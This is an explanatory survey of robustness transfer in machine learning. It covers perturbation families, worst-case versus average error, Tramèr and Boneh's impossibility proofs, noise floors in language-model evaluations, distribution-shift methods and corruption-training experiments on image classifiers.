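# Why robustness to one kind of perturbation often fails to carry over to others

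## Perturbations, families and what robustness means

In machine learning and several other sciences, a system is robust when its output stays right, or at least stays the same, while someone varies its input. Researchers test for this with perturbations, which are deliberate changes to an input or to the wording of a question. A system can handle one kind of perturbation and fail on another that looks no more serious. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. The training photographs had salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and the classifier learned to cope with it. Uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount, looks much like salt-and-pepper noise to a person. On photographs with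 uniform noise, though, the classifier did about as well as guessing, which gets one photograph in 16 right.

### Families, severity and error

A perturbation family is a set of permitted changes that all come from one kind of operation, such as every way of adding salt-and-pepper noise to a picture or every paraphrase of a question. Most families have a severity scale, which for salt-and-pepper noise is the share of pixels turned black or white. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set that applies 15 corruptions (non-adversarial degradations such as noise, blur and fog), each at five severity levels.

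Severity levels rank perturbations within a family but are little help in comparing perturbations from different families. Level-3 fog, for example, is not necessarily as severe as level-3 blur. To make scores comparable across corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network. This adjusts for how hard each corruption is for AlexNet, not for how much it changes the picture.

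Robustness under a family is then one minus the error rate under that family. There are two common ways to compute the error. For the average case, draw a change at random from S and count how often the classifier is wrong. For the worst case, search S for the most damaging change to each input, and count the input as a failure if even one change produces a wrong answer. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, write the worst-case error as

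R(f; S) = average over (x, y) of the maximum, over r in S, of 1(f(x + r) ≠ y)

Here f is the classifier, x is an input with correct label y, and r is a perturbation. The term 1(…) equals 1 when the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise.

A classifier's average robustness to a family of perturbations can be much higher than its worst-case robustness. Suppose a classifier labels 100 clean images correctly, and a family contains four changes, each of which makes it mislabel a different ten images. The classifier is 90% robust on average but only 60% robust in the worst case, because 40 of the images are mislabeled under one of the changes. The worst case is the right measure against an attacker, who will look for the most damaging change available (an adversarial perturbation). The average suits fog and cheap cameras, whose effects aren't chosen to cause errors.

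Error across several families can also be measured as an average or a worst case. If a classifier has 5% error under one family and 45% under another, the average is 25%. An attacker who can choose either family for each input causes at least 45% error, and 50% if the two sets of failures do not overlap.

### Staying right and staying the same

Measuring an error rate requires known correct answers. The flip rate, the share of cases in which a perturbation changes the verdict, can be measured without them. Invariance is the strict requirement that the output be exactly the same for every member of the family.

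Invariance alone doesn't make a classifier good. A classifier that calls every picture a dog is invariant to every perturbation, but with 16 equally common categories its accuracy is 6.25%. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. In *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 text perturbations in 11 families, Tran (2026) describes an edit that swapped easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", in multiple-choice science questions. Net accuracy barely changed for any of the language models, yet around fifty answers changed for each, because the edit made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. When there is no answer key, as with moral verdicts, robustness has to mean keeping the same verdict, and it is measured by the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change.

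### What a claim of transfer says

Transfer is the extent to which robustness to one family of perturbations brings robustness to another. Robustness to family A does not by itself imply robustness to family B, as a very small program can show.

Suppose a shop sorts its mail by converting each message to lower case and marking it as a refund request if the first word is "refund". The message "Refund my order please" has 19 letters, so there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways to capitalise it, and the rule gives the right answer for every one. But it misses "Please refund my order", which means the same thing. Converting to lower case makes the rule invariant to capitalisation but has no effect on word order. Robustness to word order doesn't guarantee robustness to capitalisation either. A second rule, which looks for the lower-case string "refund" anywhere in the original message, works for any word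 order but fails on "REFUND".

Inferring robustness to B from robustness to A requires a premise that connects the two families. One candidate is that every change in B also belongs to A. Worst-case robustness to A then guarantees at least as much worst-case robustness to B. The same premise is not enough for average-case robustness, since a system that withstands 95% of the changes in A may fail on exactly the 5% that make up B. Another candidate could be that both families disturb the same feature of the input and the system has stopped relying on that feature. This second premise is a claim about how the system works, and it needs its own evidence.

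The claim that robustness to A "brings" robustness to B is also ambiguous. It may mean that training a system to withstand A makes it withstand B, or that, across many systems, those that do well on A tend to do well on B. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) uses the second sense, in which two corruptions "overlap" when neural networks' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other. Such a correlation can hold merely because some networks are better overall, in which case training against A need not help with B.

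### What a complete claim has to name

The claim "this model is robust" leaves out most of what a reader would need to check it. Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks* with the question "Are bacteria robust?" Nobody can answer it without knowing which bacteria, which property (movement, growth, reproduction), which perturbations (temperature, pressure, nutrients) and how to measure the property's insensitivity. They think such gaps explain some apparent contradictions in their field. For instance, one study concluded that denser food webs withstand the loss of species better, while another concluded that denser networks of mutually beneficial species withstand it worse.

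In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) arrive at a similar list from the philosophy of science. On their account, a target is robust to a modifier, within a domain of changes, up to a tolerance. For example, the target might be a classifier's accuracy, the modifier the lighting in its photographs, the domain a range of lighting conditions, and the tolerance a loss of three percentage points. Changing any of the four changes the claim, and the new claim may be false even if the first was true.

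Naming the perturbation set, the severity and the measure is enough for most purposes, but a family name alone is too vague. Tran observes that research groups tend to write their own perturbation code, so "typos" may refer to different edits in different studies.

### Content-preserving changes

A change in a model's output is a fault only if the output should have stayed the same. A perturbation is content-preserving when it leaves unchanged everything that should bear on the correct answer. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish this from a perturbation that leaves the input looking identical to the original. They describe someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and tries to get it past an automated copyright filter. Any viewer will notice if the picture has been cropped or re-filmed from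 a television screen, but it is still the same match. Conversely, deleting "not" from a sentence is a tiny edit that can reverse the correct answer. The apparent size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether the output should change.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes two complementary ways a classifier can fail. It can be over-sensitive, changing its answer when the true label has not changed, or over-invariant, keeping its answer when the true label has changed. Telling these failures apart requires a source of correct labels, which the paper calls an oracle and which in practice is a person's judgment.

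Some research groups check whether their edits preserve meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts an edit to a test question as semantics-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed for it is lost. A language model judged 100 samples for each pairing of test and perturbation, and three experts also labelled 35 samples per pairing for the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

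Tran's check gave more mixed results. A judge model rated every pair as having the same meaning for formatting changes, but only 74% of pairs for word-level edits. These figures are rough because they come from just six source texts. Edits to single characters, such as swapping in look-alike letters, also scored low. Tran does not conclude that these edits destroy the meaning, since a person can still read the text, so the judge model may be wrong about them.

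It is harder to tell whether a perturbation preserves what matters in moral cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) altered dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Two reviewers read 100 of the altered versions and agreed that the core conflict had survived in all of them. But in one type of alteration the narrator adds, "I don't think I did anything wrong here", which the researchers allow could be either empty rhetoric or evidence about the narrator. Choosing between these readings means taking a position on what is morally relevant, which is much of what judging the dilemma involves.

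### The noise floor

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change when someone repeats the unperturbed question.

Suppose a model answers "at fault" to a dilemma nine times out of ten and "not at fault" otherwise. Two runs of the identical question disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Over many such dilemmas, a rewording with no effect will therefore show a flip rate of 18%, which is the floor. If the rewording lowers the chance of "at fault" to 0.7, the flip rate becomes 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 34%, and only the 16 points above the floor are evidence of an effect. A rewording can also change the model's behaviour and produce a flip rate below the floor. If it makes the model answer "at fault" every time, for example, the flip rate is 10%.

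The floor and the flip rate should be calculated the same way, but in published figures they are not always. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, surface edits such as changing the weather in a story flipped 7.5% of verdicts, against a floor of 8.3%, while retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Their floor is the share of dilemmas in which three runs did not all agree, whereas their flip rate compares one new verdict with the most common of three earlier ones. For the model in the example above, the first method gives 27% and the second gives 12% with no perturbation at all. A flip rate slightly below that floor is therefore weak evidence that surface edits do nothing. The point-of-view result is well above the floor.

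Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, does not always remove the floor. *Instability Floors* (2026) explains that temperature affects only the choice among candidate words. The candidates' scores can still vary, because the order of the arithmetic that produces them depends on the hardware, the numerical precision and the other requests the server is handling. Three of the four models tested on local machines reached a floor of zero, while one hosted model stayed at 2.3%. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that between 0.7% and 2.7% of cases changed at least once on repeated runs at temperature zero.

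A flip rate above the noise floor shows that an edit had an effect, but every edit changes several things at once. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of a model's answers flipped. Paraphrasing a sentence flipped 14.1%, a difference well within chance, so the first result is not good evidence of sensitivity to gender. To attribute flips to a particular factor, a study needs a second baseline, the flip rate under some harmless edit of about the same size.

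### The claim about moral reflection

Moral reflection means repeatedly revising moral judgments and principles in light of each other and of new considerations. To claim that it converges is to claim that it reaches the same moral endpoint from different starting points or by different routes. A robustness test can provide evidence for this claim. Someone alters the starting point slightly, perhaps by changing a few initial judgments or presenting the arguments in another order, lets the reflection run, and compares the endpoints. The alterations form a perturbation family, and the endpoint is the output. Anyone who infers from matching endpoints that reflection would also converge under other kinds of alteration is making a claim of transfer.

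## Proofs about when robustness carries over and when it cannot

Each of the two mail-sorting rules described earlier fails on the family of changes that the other withstands. A third rule, which converts the message to lower case and then looks for "refund" anywhere in it, withstands both families. Tramèr and Boneh proved that such a rule does not always exist by constructing a classification problem in which no classifier can withstand two particular families at once.

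### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each input in the problem has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features. The strong feature, x0, equals y with probability p0 and −y otherwise. The weak features, x1 to xd, are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1. Because η is small, one weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the sum of thousands of them predicts it well.

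An attacker can change the features up to a size limit, and the two families measure size differently. The l∞ ("l-infinity") norm is the largest change to any single feature, so an l∞ limit lets the attacker alter every feature, but only slightly. The l1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the features, so an l1 limit lets the attacker put the whole change into one feature. In a picture, an l∞ attack looks like faint noise everywhere, while an l1 attack can completely change the color of a few pixels.

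Theorem 1 limits l∞ perturbations to size 2η and l1 perturbations to size 2. Any classifier's worst-case error, averaged over these two families, is then at least 1/2. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error of exactly 1/2.

The proof compares two attacked inputs. If the label is +1, the l∞ attacker can lower every weak feature by 2η. The weak features then have exactly the distribution they would have if the label were −1, while x0 still points to +1. If the label is −1, the l1 attacker can flip the sign of x0, a change of size 2, so that x0 again points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. The two attacked inputs have the same distribution but opposite labels, so a classifier is right on one exactly as often as it is wrong on the other. The same holds with the signs reversed. The accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and better attacks can only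 lower the total.

Suppose d = 10,000, η = 0.02 and p0 = 0.95, so the l∞ limit is 0.04. One natural rule is to answer with the sign of x0, and another is to use the sign of the sum of the weak features.

| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, l∞ changes up to 0.04 | Accuracy, l1 changes up to 2 | Average error over the two families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x0 | 95% | 95% | 0% | 52.5% |
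| Sign of the weak features' sum | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 50.1% |

The second row follows from the distribution of the sum, which has mean 200y and standard deviation 100. Without an attack, the sum has the right sign unless it falls at least two standard deviations from its mean toward zero, so the sign is right 97.7% of the time. The l∞ attacker can move each of the 10,000 features by 0.04, which shifts the sum by 400 and turns a mean of 200 into −200. The l1 attacker can shift the sum by only 2.

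Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations, meaning that no classifier for a two-class problem has an average error below 1/2 across the two families. Each family in the example destroys the feature that the other leaves intact, so a classifier can't rely on both. The conflict also depends on how large the perturbations are. If the l1 limit were 0.5, the attacker could move x0 from 1 to 0.5 but not change its sign, and the first rule would keep its 95% accuracy under both families.

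### Noise and rotation

Tramèr and Boneh use the same problem to get a slightly weaker result for l∞ noise paired with small rotations and translations of an image. They arrange the features in a grid and let x0 vary a little around y. The weak features are statistically interchangeable, so rearranging them doesn't change their distribution. The only effect of a rotation or translation is therefore to move x0 to one of N positions. For example, translations of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

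If a classifier ignores the positions x0 can be moved to and relies on the remaining weak features, l∞ noise defeats it. If it relies on x0, a translation can hide x0 among the weak features. Theorem 2 shows that the average error over the two families of perturbations is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of possible positions. Robustness to the two families is only nearly mutually exclusive because a displaced x0 leaves a slight statistical trace, which becomes harder to detect as N grows.

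With N = 49, η = 2/√d and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error below 10% under the noise, and another has an error below 10% under the translations. But any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%, according to the paper's numerical estimate.

### Choosing between attacks and blending them

So far the attacker has used one family or the other. An attacker could also split the perturbation budget between them, for example by adding noise at 60% of its limit and a rotation at 40% of its own.

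A linear classifier has the same error against an attacker who blends l_p perturbation families (those that measure size by a norm such as l1 or l∞) as against one who picks the better family for each input. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and classifies by the sign of the total. A blend of an l1 change and an l∞ change moves that total by a weighted average of the amounts the two full-strength changes would move it, and that average can't exceed the larger amount.

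Unlike linear classifiers, non-linear ones can be more vulnerable to an attacker who blends two kinds of perturbation than to one who must choose between them. Tramèr and Boneh give an example in which perturbations are limited to 3/√d in l∞ and 3 in l1, and the weak features have mean 2y/√d, where y is the label. A certain non-linear classifier has an error of at most 35% if the attacker must choose either l∞ or l1. An attacker who blends them can use a third of the l1 limit to set the feature x0 to zero and two thirds of the l∞ limit to shift the mean of every weak feature to zero. Every classifier is then wrong half the time, because the input contains no information about the label.

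Combining noise with rotation is stronger still, because it works even against linear classifiers. Theorem 4 shows that, under mild conditions on the weights, the combination causes strictly more errors than an attacker who may choose either noise or rotation for each input. This is because moving x0 to a nearby position can do as much damage as moving it anywhere within reach, which leaves part of the rotation allowance to use for noise.

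### From the proofs to trained networks

Tramèr and Boneh then trained neural networks on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They used adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked images. They trained some networks against one family of perturbations and others against several. For those trained against several, they used the most damaging attack for each image.

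Training against several families usually raised error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against each alone. On CIFAR-10, the best single-family networks reached 71.0% accuracy under l∞ and 66.2% under l1. Without any trade-off, a joint network could therefore have reached 66.2% against an attacker free to use either, but it reached 61.1%. For l∞ noise and rotation on MNIST, the joint network could have reached 91.4% but reached 83.8%.

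Blending two kinds of perturbation had the effects that the proofs predict. On MNIST, blending noise and rotation lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. On CIFAR-10, blending l∞ and l1 perturbations lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%, roughly as expected if the networks are close to linear around each image.

Training against l∞, l1 and l2 perturbations together worked much worse on MNIST. (The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance and falls between the other two.) The jointly trained network reached about 50% accuracy against the three families, while networks trained on a single family scored at least 71.8% against that family. The training method was partly responsible. The networks learned a threshold that ignores small changes to a pixel, which defends well against l∞ noise but not against larger changes to a few pixels. The attacks used in training missed these larger changes because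 they follow the slope of the network's error, which is flat below the threshold. A network trained only against l∞ noise seemed to have 78.1% accuracy under a slope-following l2 attack, but its accuracy fell to 14.0% under an attack that used only the network's answers.

These experiments fit the theory only loosely. The CIFAR-10 network trained against l1 changes scored 53.4% under l∞ changes, where an undefended network scored 0%, so a good deal of robustness carried over even though the two families are mutually exclusive in the constructed problem. Much less carried over in the other direction, with the l∞ network scoring 16.4% under l1. Tramèr and Boneh warn that their problem is far simpler than real data and need not be evidence that such failures are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that trained networks may rely on superficial statistics that behave somewhat like the features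 in the constructed problem.

The proof shows that for some classification problems, no classifier can be robust to both families of perturbations. It doesn't show how many real problems are like that. A trade-off in trained networks also doesn't show that the data make the trade-off unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh point out that rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. A program could therefore check for black edges and pass the image to either a rotation-trained or a noise-trained network. That program would have the best possible average accuracy over the two families, but joint training did not find this solution.

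### Guarantees that reach beyond the tested family

Other proofs identify conditions under which robustness does carry over, beyond the simple case in which the new family lies inside the old one. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, studied the harder case in which the test family T contains the training family S and more besides. They split a classifier into a part h, which turns an input into a list of features, and a part that turns the features into an answer. The variation of h over T is

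V(h, T) = average over inputs x of the maximum, over x₁ and x₂ in T(x), of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖

where T(x) is the set of altered versions of x. In words, it is how far apart two altered versions of the same input can be once the network has turned them into features. Their theorem bounds the increase in worst-case loss from S to T by V(h, T) times a constant, which depends on how sharply the answer and the loss respond to the features. If the features barely move under the new family, the answers can't get much worse.

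This formalizes the idea that robustness carries over when a system no longer relies on whatever the new family of perturbations disturbs. In the example above, x0 varies by at most 0.08 across the l∞ family and by 4 across the l1 family, so stability under the first is not evidence of stability under the second.

Because V(h, T) depends on the unseen family, Dai and colleagues assume a known relation between variation over S and variation over T. Anyone using the result has to justify that assumption case by case. In practice, penalising variation over the training family still improved robustness to unseen attacks on several image datasets.

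*Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) showed that a classifier robust to both l1 and l∞ changes is also robust to changes in every norm between them, including l2. Suppose that no l1 change up to 1 and no l∞ change up to 0.1 alters the classifier's answer on a 784-pixel MNIST image. Then no l2 change up to about 0.105 alters it either, because any such change must stay within one of those two limits. This is only slightly more than the 0.1 that the l∞ guarantee provides by itself.

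For a linear classifier, the guaranteed l2 distance rises to 0.316, three times as far. Its boundary between two answers is flat, and a flat boundary that misses both sets also misses every point on a line between them. Many neural networks are linear within small regions of the input space, so Croce and Hein trained networks to push the edges of those regions, along with the boundaries between answers, away from the training images.

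They then measured the share of test images for which they could not rule out a successful l1, l2 or l∞ attack. This share was 20.8% on MNIST and 64.6% on CIFAR-10 for their own networks, and at or near 100% for most other training methods, including those built to give guarantees for a single norm. However, the new method had a higher error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 47.0% compared with 23.3% for ordinary training.

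Attacks can fail even when a network has no robustness guarantee. An MNIST network with ordinary l∞ adversarial training had no guarantee for any test image, yet the attacks that Croce and Hein tried broke only 4.7% of them. Tramèr and Boneh's l∞-trained network kept only 6.8% accuracy against attacks in the same three norms, but they allowed perturbations three to ten times larger, which probably explains much of the difference.

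### Shifts in directions already seen

The attacks above alter one input at a time. Statisticians have studied a related problem, in which the whole population changes between training and use, such as when a model trained on data from some hospitals is used for patients at another.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a method for predicting a quantity Y from measurements X when the training data come from different sources. A variable A, the anchor, records the source, such as the laboratory or the period. The method splits the prediction error into a part that A explains and a part that it doesn't, and minimises

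average of (part not explained by A)² + γ × average of (part explained by A)²

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between sources.

If the variables depend on one another linearly, this quantity equals the worst average squared error over all shifts in the directions in which A already moved the data, with a size of up to √γ times the variation in training. The variation in the training data therefore determines both which perturbations the guarantee covers and how severe they can be.

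A small system from the paper shows what each choice buys. A hidden variable H affects both X and Y, and the anchor A takes the values +1 and −1:

X = A + H + noise, and Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. Each method predicts Y as a coefficient times X. The true causal effect of X on Y is 1, least squares gives 5/3, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 9/7. At test time someone replaces A with a fixed shift in X, or shifts H instead. Working out the average squared error from the equations gives:

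| Method | No shift | X shifted by 2.2 | X shifted by 5 | H shifted by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (5/3) | 3.2 | 5.4 | 14.3 | 47.7 |
| Anchor regression (9/7) | 4.0 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 77.5 |
| Causal effect (1) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 105.0 |

The causal coefficient has the same error however far X shifts, but it has the largest error of the three when H shifts. Testing it only with shifts in X, even very large ones, would not reveal this. In a similar example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that the causal coefficient did worse than least squares for every size of shift in H. Anchor regression can protect against shifts in H only if the anchor affected H in the training data, and here it affected only X.

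Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, worked out the best any method can do when the shift takes a new direction. Training data determine the true coefficients only along directions in which the data varied. Many sets of coefficients fit the training data equally well but differ along the other directions, so even the best method has a worst-case error that grows in proportion to the strength of the new shift. If that shift is large, the best method makes no use of the new directions. When every test shift is in a new direction, anchor regression loses its extra protection because its worst-case error grows as fast as that of least squares.

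They tested this on gene activity data from experiments that switched off particular genes. The task was to predict one gene's activity from three others, after training on normal cells and on cells with one of the three switched off. When the test cells had the same gene switched off, anchor regression and a closely related method did best. As the share of test cells with a different gene switched off increased, existing robust methods fell further behind a method designed for unseen directions.

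More varied training data may not be enough to make robustness carry over. Invariant risk minimization, a method from 2019, trains on several environments and looks for features on which the same classifier is best in all of them. It is meant to select only features with a stable relation to the label. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with stable features and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. When the data are a linear function of these features, the method's best solution uses only the stable ones if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features. With scans from ten hospitals, for example, the method would fail if ten or more features had a relation to the label that varied by hospital.

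To pass the test, a combination of environmental features must be equally useful in every training environment, which sets one equation per environment. Such a combination generally exists when there are at least as many features as environments. Adding it to the stable features also lowers the training error, so the method uses both.

For non-linear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only stable features near the training environments and the ordinary solution everywhere else. With many environmental features, it passes the method's test almost perfectly. In an environment that reverses the relation between those features and the label, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. This proves that a predictor can look invariant in training and fail almost completely elsewhere, but not that training would produce one. It is a weaker kind of result than Tramèr and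 Boneh's Theorem 1, which covers every classifier.

### Robustness to changes that matter

All of these results treat an unchanged prediction as correct, but a family of perturbations defined by size can include some that change the correct answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that one can alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's internal activity. Adversarial training can make this worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand changes up to a given norm are more vulnerable than undefended ones to edits that change the correct label.

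*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* traces the problem to how researchers measure the size of a perturbation. In one example, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by the same l2 distance as imperceptible random noise. A classifier whose output stays the same under every change of that size must give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch. If the limit is small enough to exclude the pineapple, larger changes that leave the bird recognisable may still cause errors. A perfect measure of distance would solve this, but finding one is as hard as the original classification task, because anyone who had it could classify every new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known one.

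The paper's experiments used a network mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST under l∞ changes of up to 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The researchers used an automated method to alter 100 digits within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. The network gave the original label for 96% of the altered images, but its labels matched the ones people gave them only 63% of the time. For 50 digits that one researcher altered by hand, the labels matched 12% of the time. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it relied on the false assumption that the right answer never changes within the limit.

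Such a network can still score well on ordinary tests, because datasets contain clues that are predictive and hard to disturb. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and noise of size 0.4 does not remove it. The same clue is presumably of little use for handwriting in general.

The unwanted invariance also carried over to larger changes more readily than the robustness did. A network trained against l∞ changes of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4, but training at 0.2 was enough to make a network worse than an undefended one at noticing label-changing edits of 0.3 and above. Adding small rotations and translations to the training, which don't change a digit's identity, made networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large l∞ changes still did worse than an undefended network.

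## Training an image classifier on one corruption and testing it on others

Researchers can test most directly whether robustness carries over by training two copies of a network identically, except that one also learns from images altered by corruption family A. They then test both copies on family B, which neither has seen. If the copy trained on A does better on B by more than run-to-run variation, the training on A caused the improvement. A correlation across already-trained networks can't establish this. Image classifiers suit such experiments because a program can alter any number of images without changing their correct labels.

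Most of the experiments below date from 2018 to 2020 and used convolutional networks, then the standard design for recognising images. They still provide the clearest evidence about cause and effect, but their scores are out of date. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports error on ImageNet-C relative to AlexNet's, which is set at 100. A conventionally trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, scores 76.7. The same design scores 66.5 with a modern training recipe, and the newer ConvNeXt scores 53.6.

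### Eight conditions learned, one left out

The classifier that was trained on salt-and-pepper noise and failed on uniform noise was part of a larger experiment. Geirhos and colleagues trained nine ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on a different condition, and tested every network on every condition. The conditions included ordinary colour photographs, greyscale, low contrast, blur, rotation and the two kinds of noise.

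The specialised networks beat human observers by a large margin on the distortions they had trained on. On other distortions, they did slightly better than the network trained only on ordinary photographs in a few cases and worse in others. Accuracy on either type of noise stayed close to chance unless the network had trained on that same type.

Eight more networks trained on a mixture of uniform noise and one other condition. Their scores rose, even on a few distortions outside the mixture. However, these networks had trained for twice as long, and a network that trained equally long on uniform noise alone also improved, so longer training may explain most of the gain.

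In the last design, the networks trained on eight of the nine conditions, leaving out one of the two types of noise. A single network could reach high accuracy on all eight, but it scored only 11–14% on the noise left out of its training. Guessing gives 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scores over 70%, so training on the other type of noise had helped very little.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to some families of perturbations can rule out robustness to others. Their proof doesn't explain this failure, because a network trained on both kinds of noise handled both. A suitable classifier existed, but training on the other eight conditions didn't produce it.

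Human vision is further evidence that broad robustness is possible. Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 human judgments of images altered in twelve ways. Observers saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. People and three networks trained on ordinary photographs did about equally well after minor colour changes. People did better on every other alteration, and much better on uniform noise, blur and rotation. The networks' errors also became concentrated in a few categories, and one network labelled almost every picture a bottle under strong uniform noise.

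The comparison is not quite even, because people have spent their lives looking through rain, dusk and dirty windows, while these three networks had trained without the distortions. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their observers had certainly never seen many of the exact alterations. That is a fair answer for something like scrambled wave patterns, but less so for blur. Each experiment also had only three to six observers, and nobody measured human accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise, which the researchers expected to resemble accuracy on uniform noise. The data therefore show that one visual system can handle many unfamiliar distortions, but they don't measure how much practice on one kind of noise helps a person with another.

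### Coarse structure and fine detail

Training on noise improves accuracy on some other corruptions and greatly reduces it on a few. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount drawn from a bell curve to each pixel. The network was more accurate than one trained ordinarily on shot noise (92% versus 68%) and glass blur (80% versus 57%), but less accurate on fog (72% versus 90%) and reduced contrast (57% versus 82%).

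They explain this pattern with Fourier analysis, which breaks an image down into a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry its coarse structure, such as large areas of light and colour. High-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry fine detail. The explanation has four steps:

1. A network can classify images using either kind of information. With everything but the coarsest structure removed, ImageNet pictures look like blobs of colour, yet a network trained on them was right more than 30% of the time. Another network exceeded 50% using only fine detail that people can barely see.
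2. Corruptions damage different frequencies. Most of the energy in a natural photograph is at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all of them, so the noise swamps the fine detail first. Many blurs remove or change fine detail too. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter the coarse structure.
3. In noisy training images, fine detail is a poor guide to the label, so the network learns to rely on coarse structure.
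4. The network then copes better when a corruption damages fine detail and worse when it damages coarse structure.

In this example, the network stops relying on whatever a family of perturbations disturbs. The drawback is that it has to rely more heavily on something else.

Adversarial training has a similar effect. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found that it lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% on the most severe contrast reduction in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark. Training on Gaussian noise lowered that accuracy to 19.36%.

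Yin and colleagues tested the explanation by adding one wave pattern at a time to the images, always of the same overall size. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks did far better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the lowest. When the researchers instead added noise made up of only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the other two.

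Yin and colleagues tested a network trained without noise by putting a filter in front of it that removed fine detail from every image, which forced the network to use coarse structure. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 57% to 88% for glass blur and fell from 82% to 69% for reduced contrast. On ImageNet, they used a filter that removed coarse structure, which raised accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and lowered it on Gaussian noise from 45% to 40%. Changing which frequencies a network can use is therefore enough to produce much of the pattern of gains and losses.

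Noise training doesn't help with every corruption that damages fine detail. On CIFAR-10-C, it improved accuracy on three of the five blurs but slightly lowered it on defocus and motion blur.

### Noise with fog's frequencies

If only frequency mattered, training a network on low-frequency noise should protect it against fog. To test this, Yin and colleagues measured how much fog changes each wave pattern in an image on average, generated random noise with the same profile, and trained a network on images with this "fog noise" added.

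The training made the network worse at recognising objects in fog. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe. The network did become more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but that robustness didn't carry over to fog, even though fog has the same average frequency profile as the corruption used in training.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the two ends of the frequency scale differ because photographs contain so much of their information at low frequencies that a network can do without fine detail but not coarse structure. The noise also matched fog only in the average strength of each wave. The waves in the noise vary independently, while fog forms coherent patches of haze. A network could therefore learn to discount the noise without learning anything useful about fog.

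The frequency account thus predicts fairly well what happens after training on images with degraded fine detail, but it fails for at least one kind of training on images with degraded coarse structure. Two families of corruptions can disturb the same broad feature without robustness to one carrying over to the other.

### Variety in training

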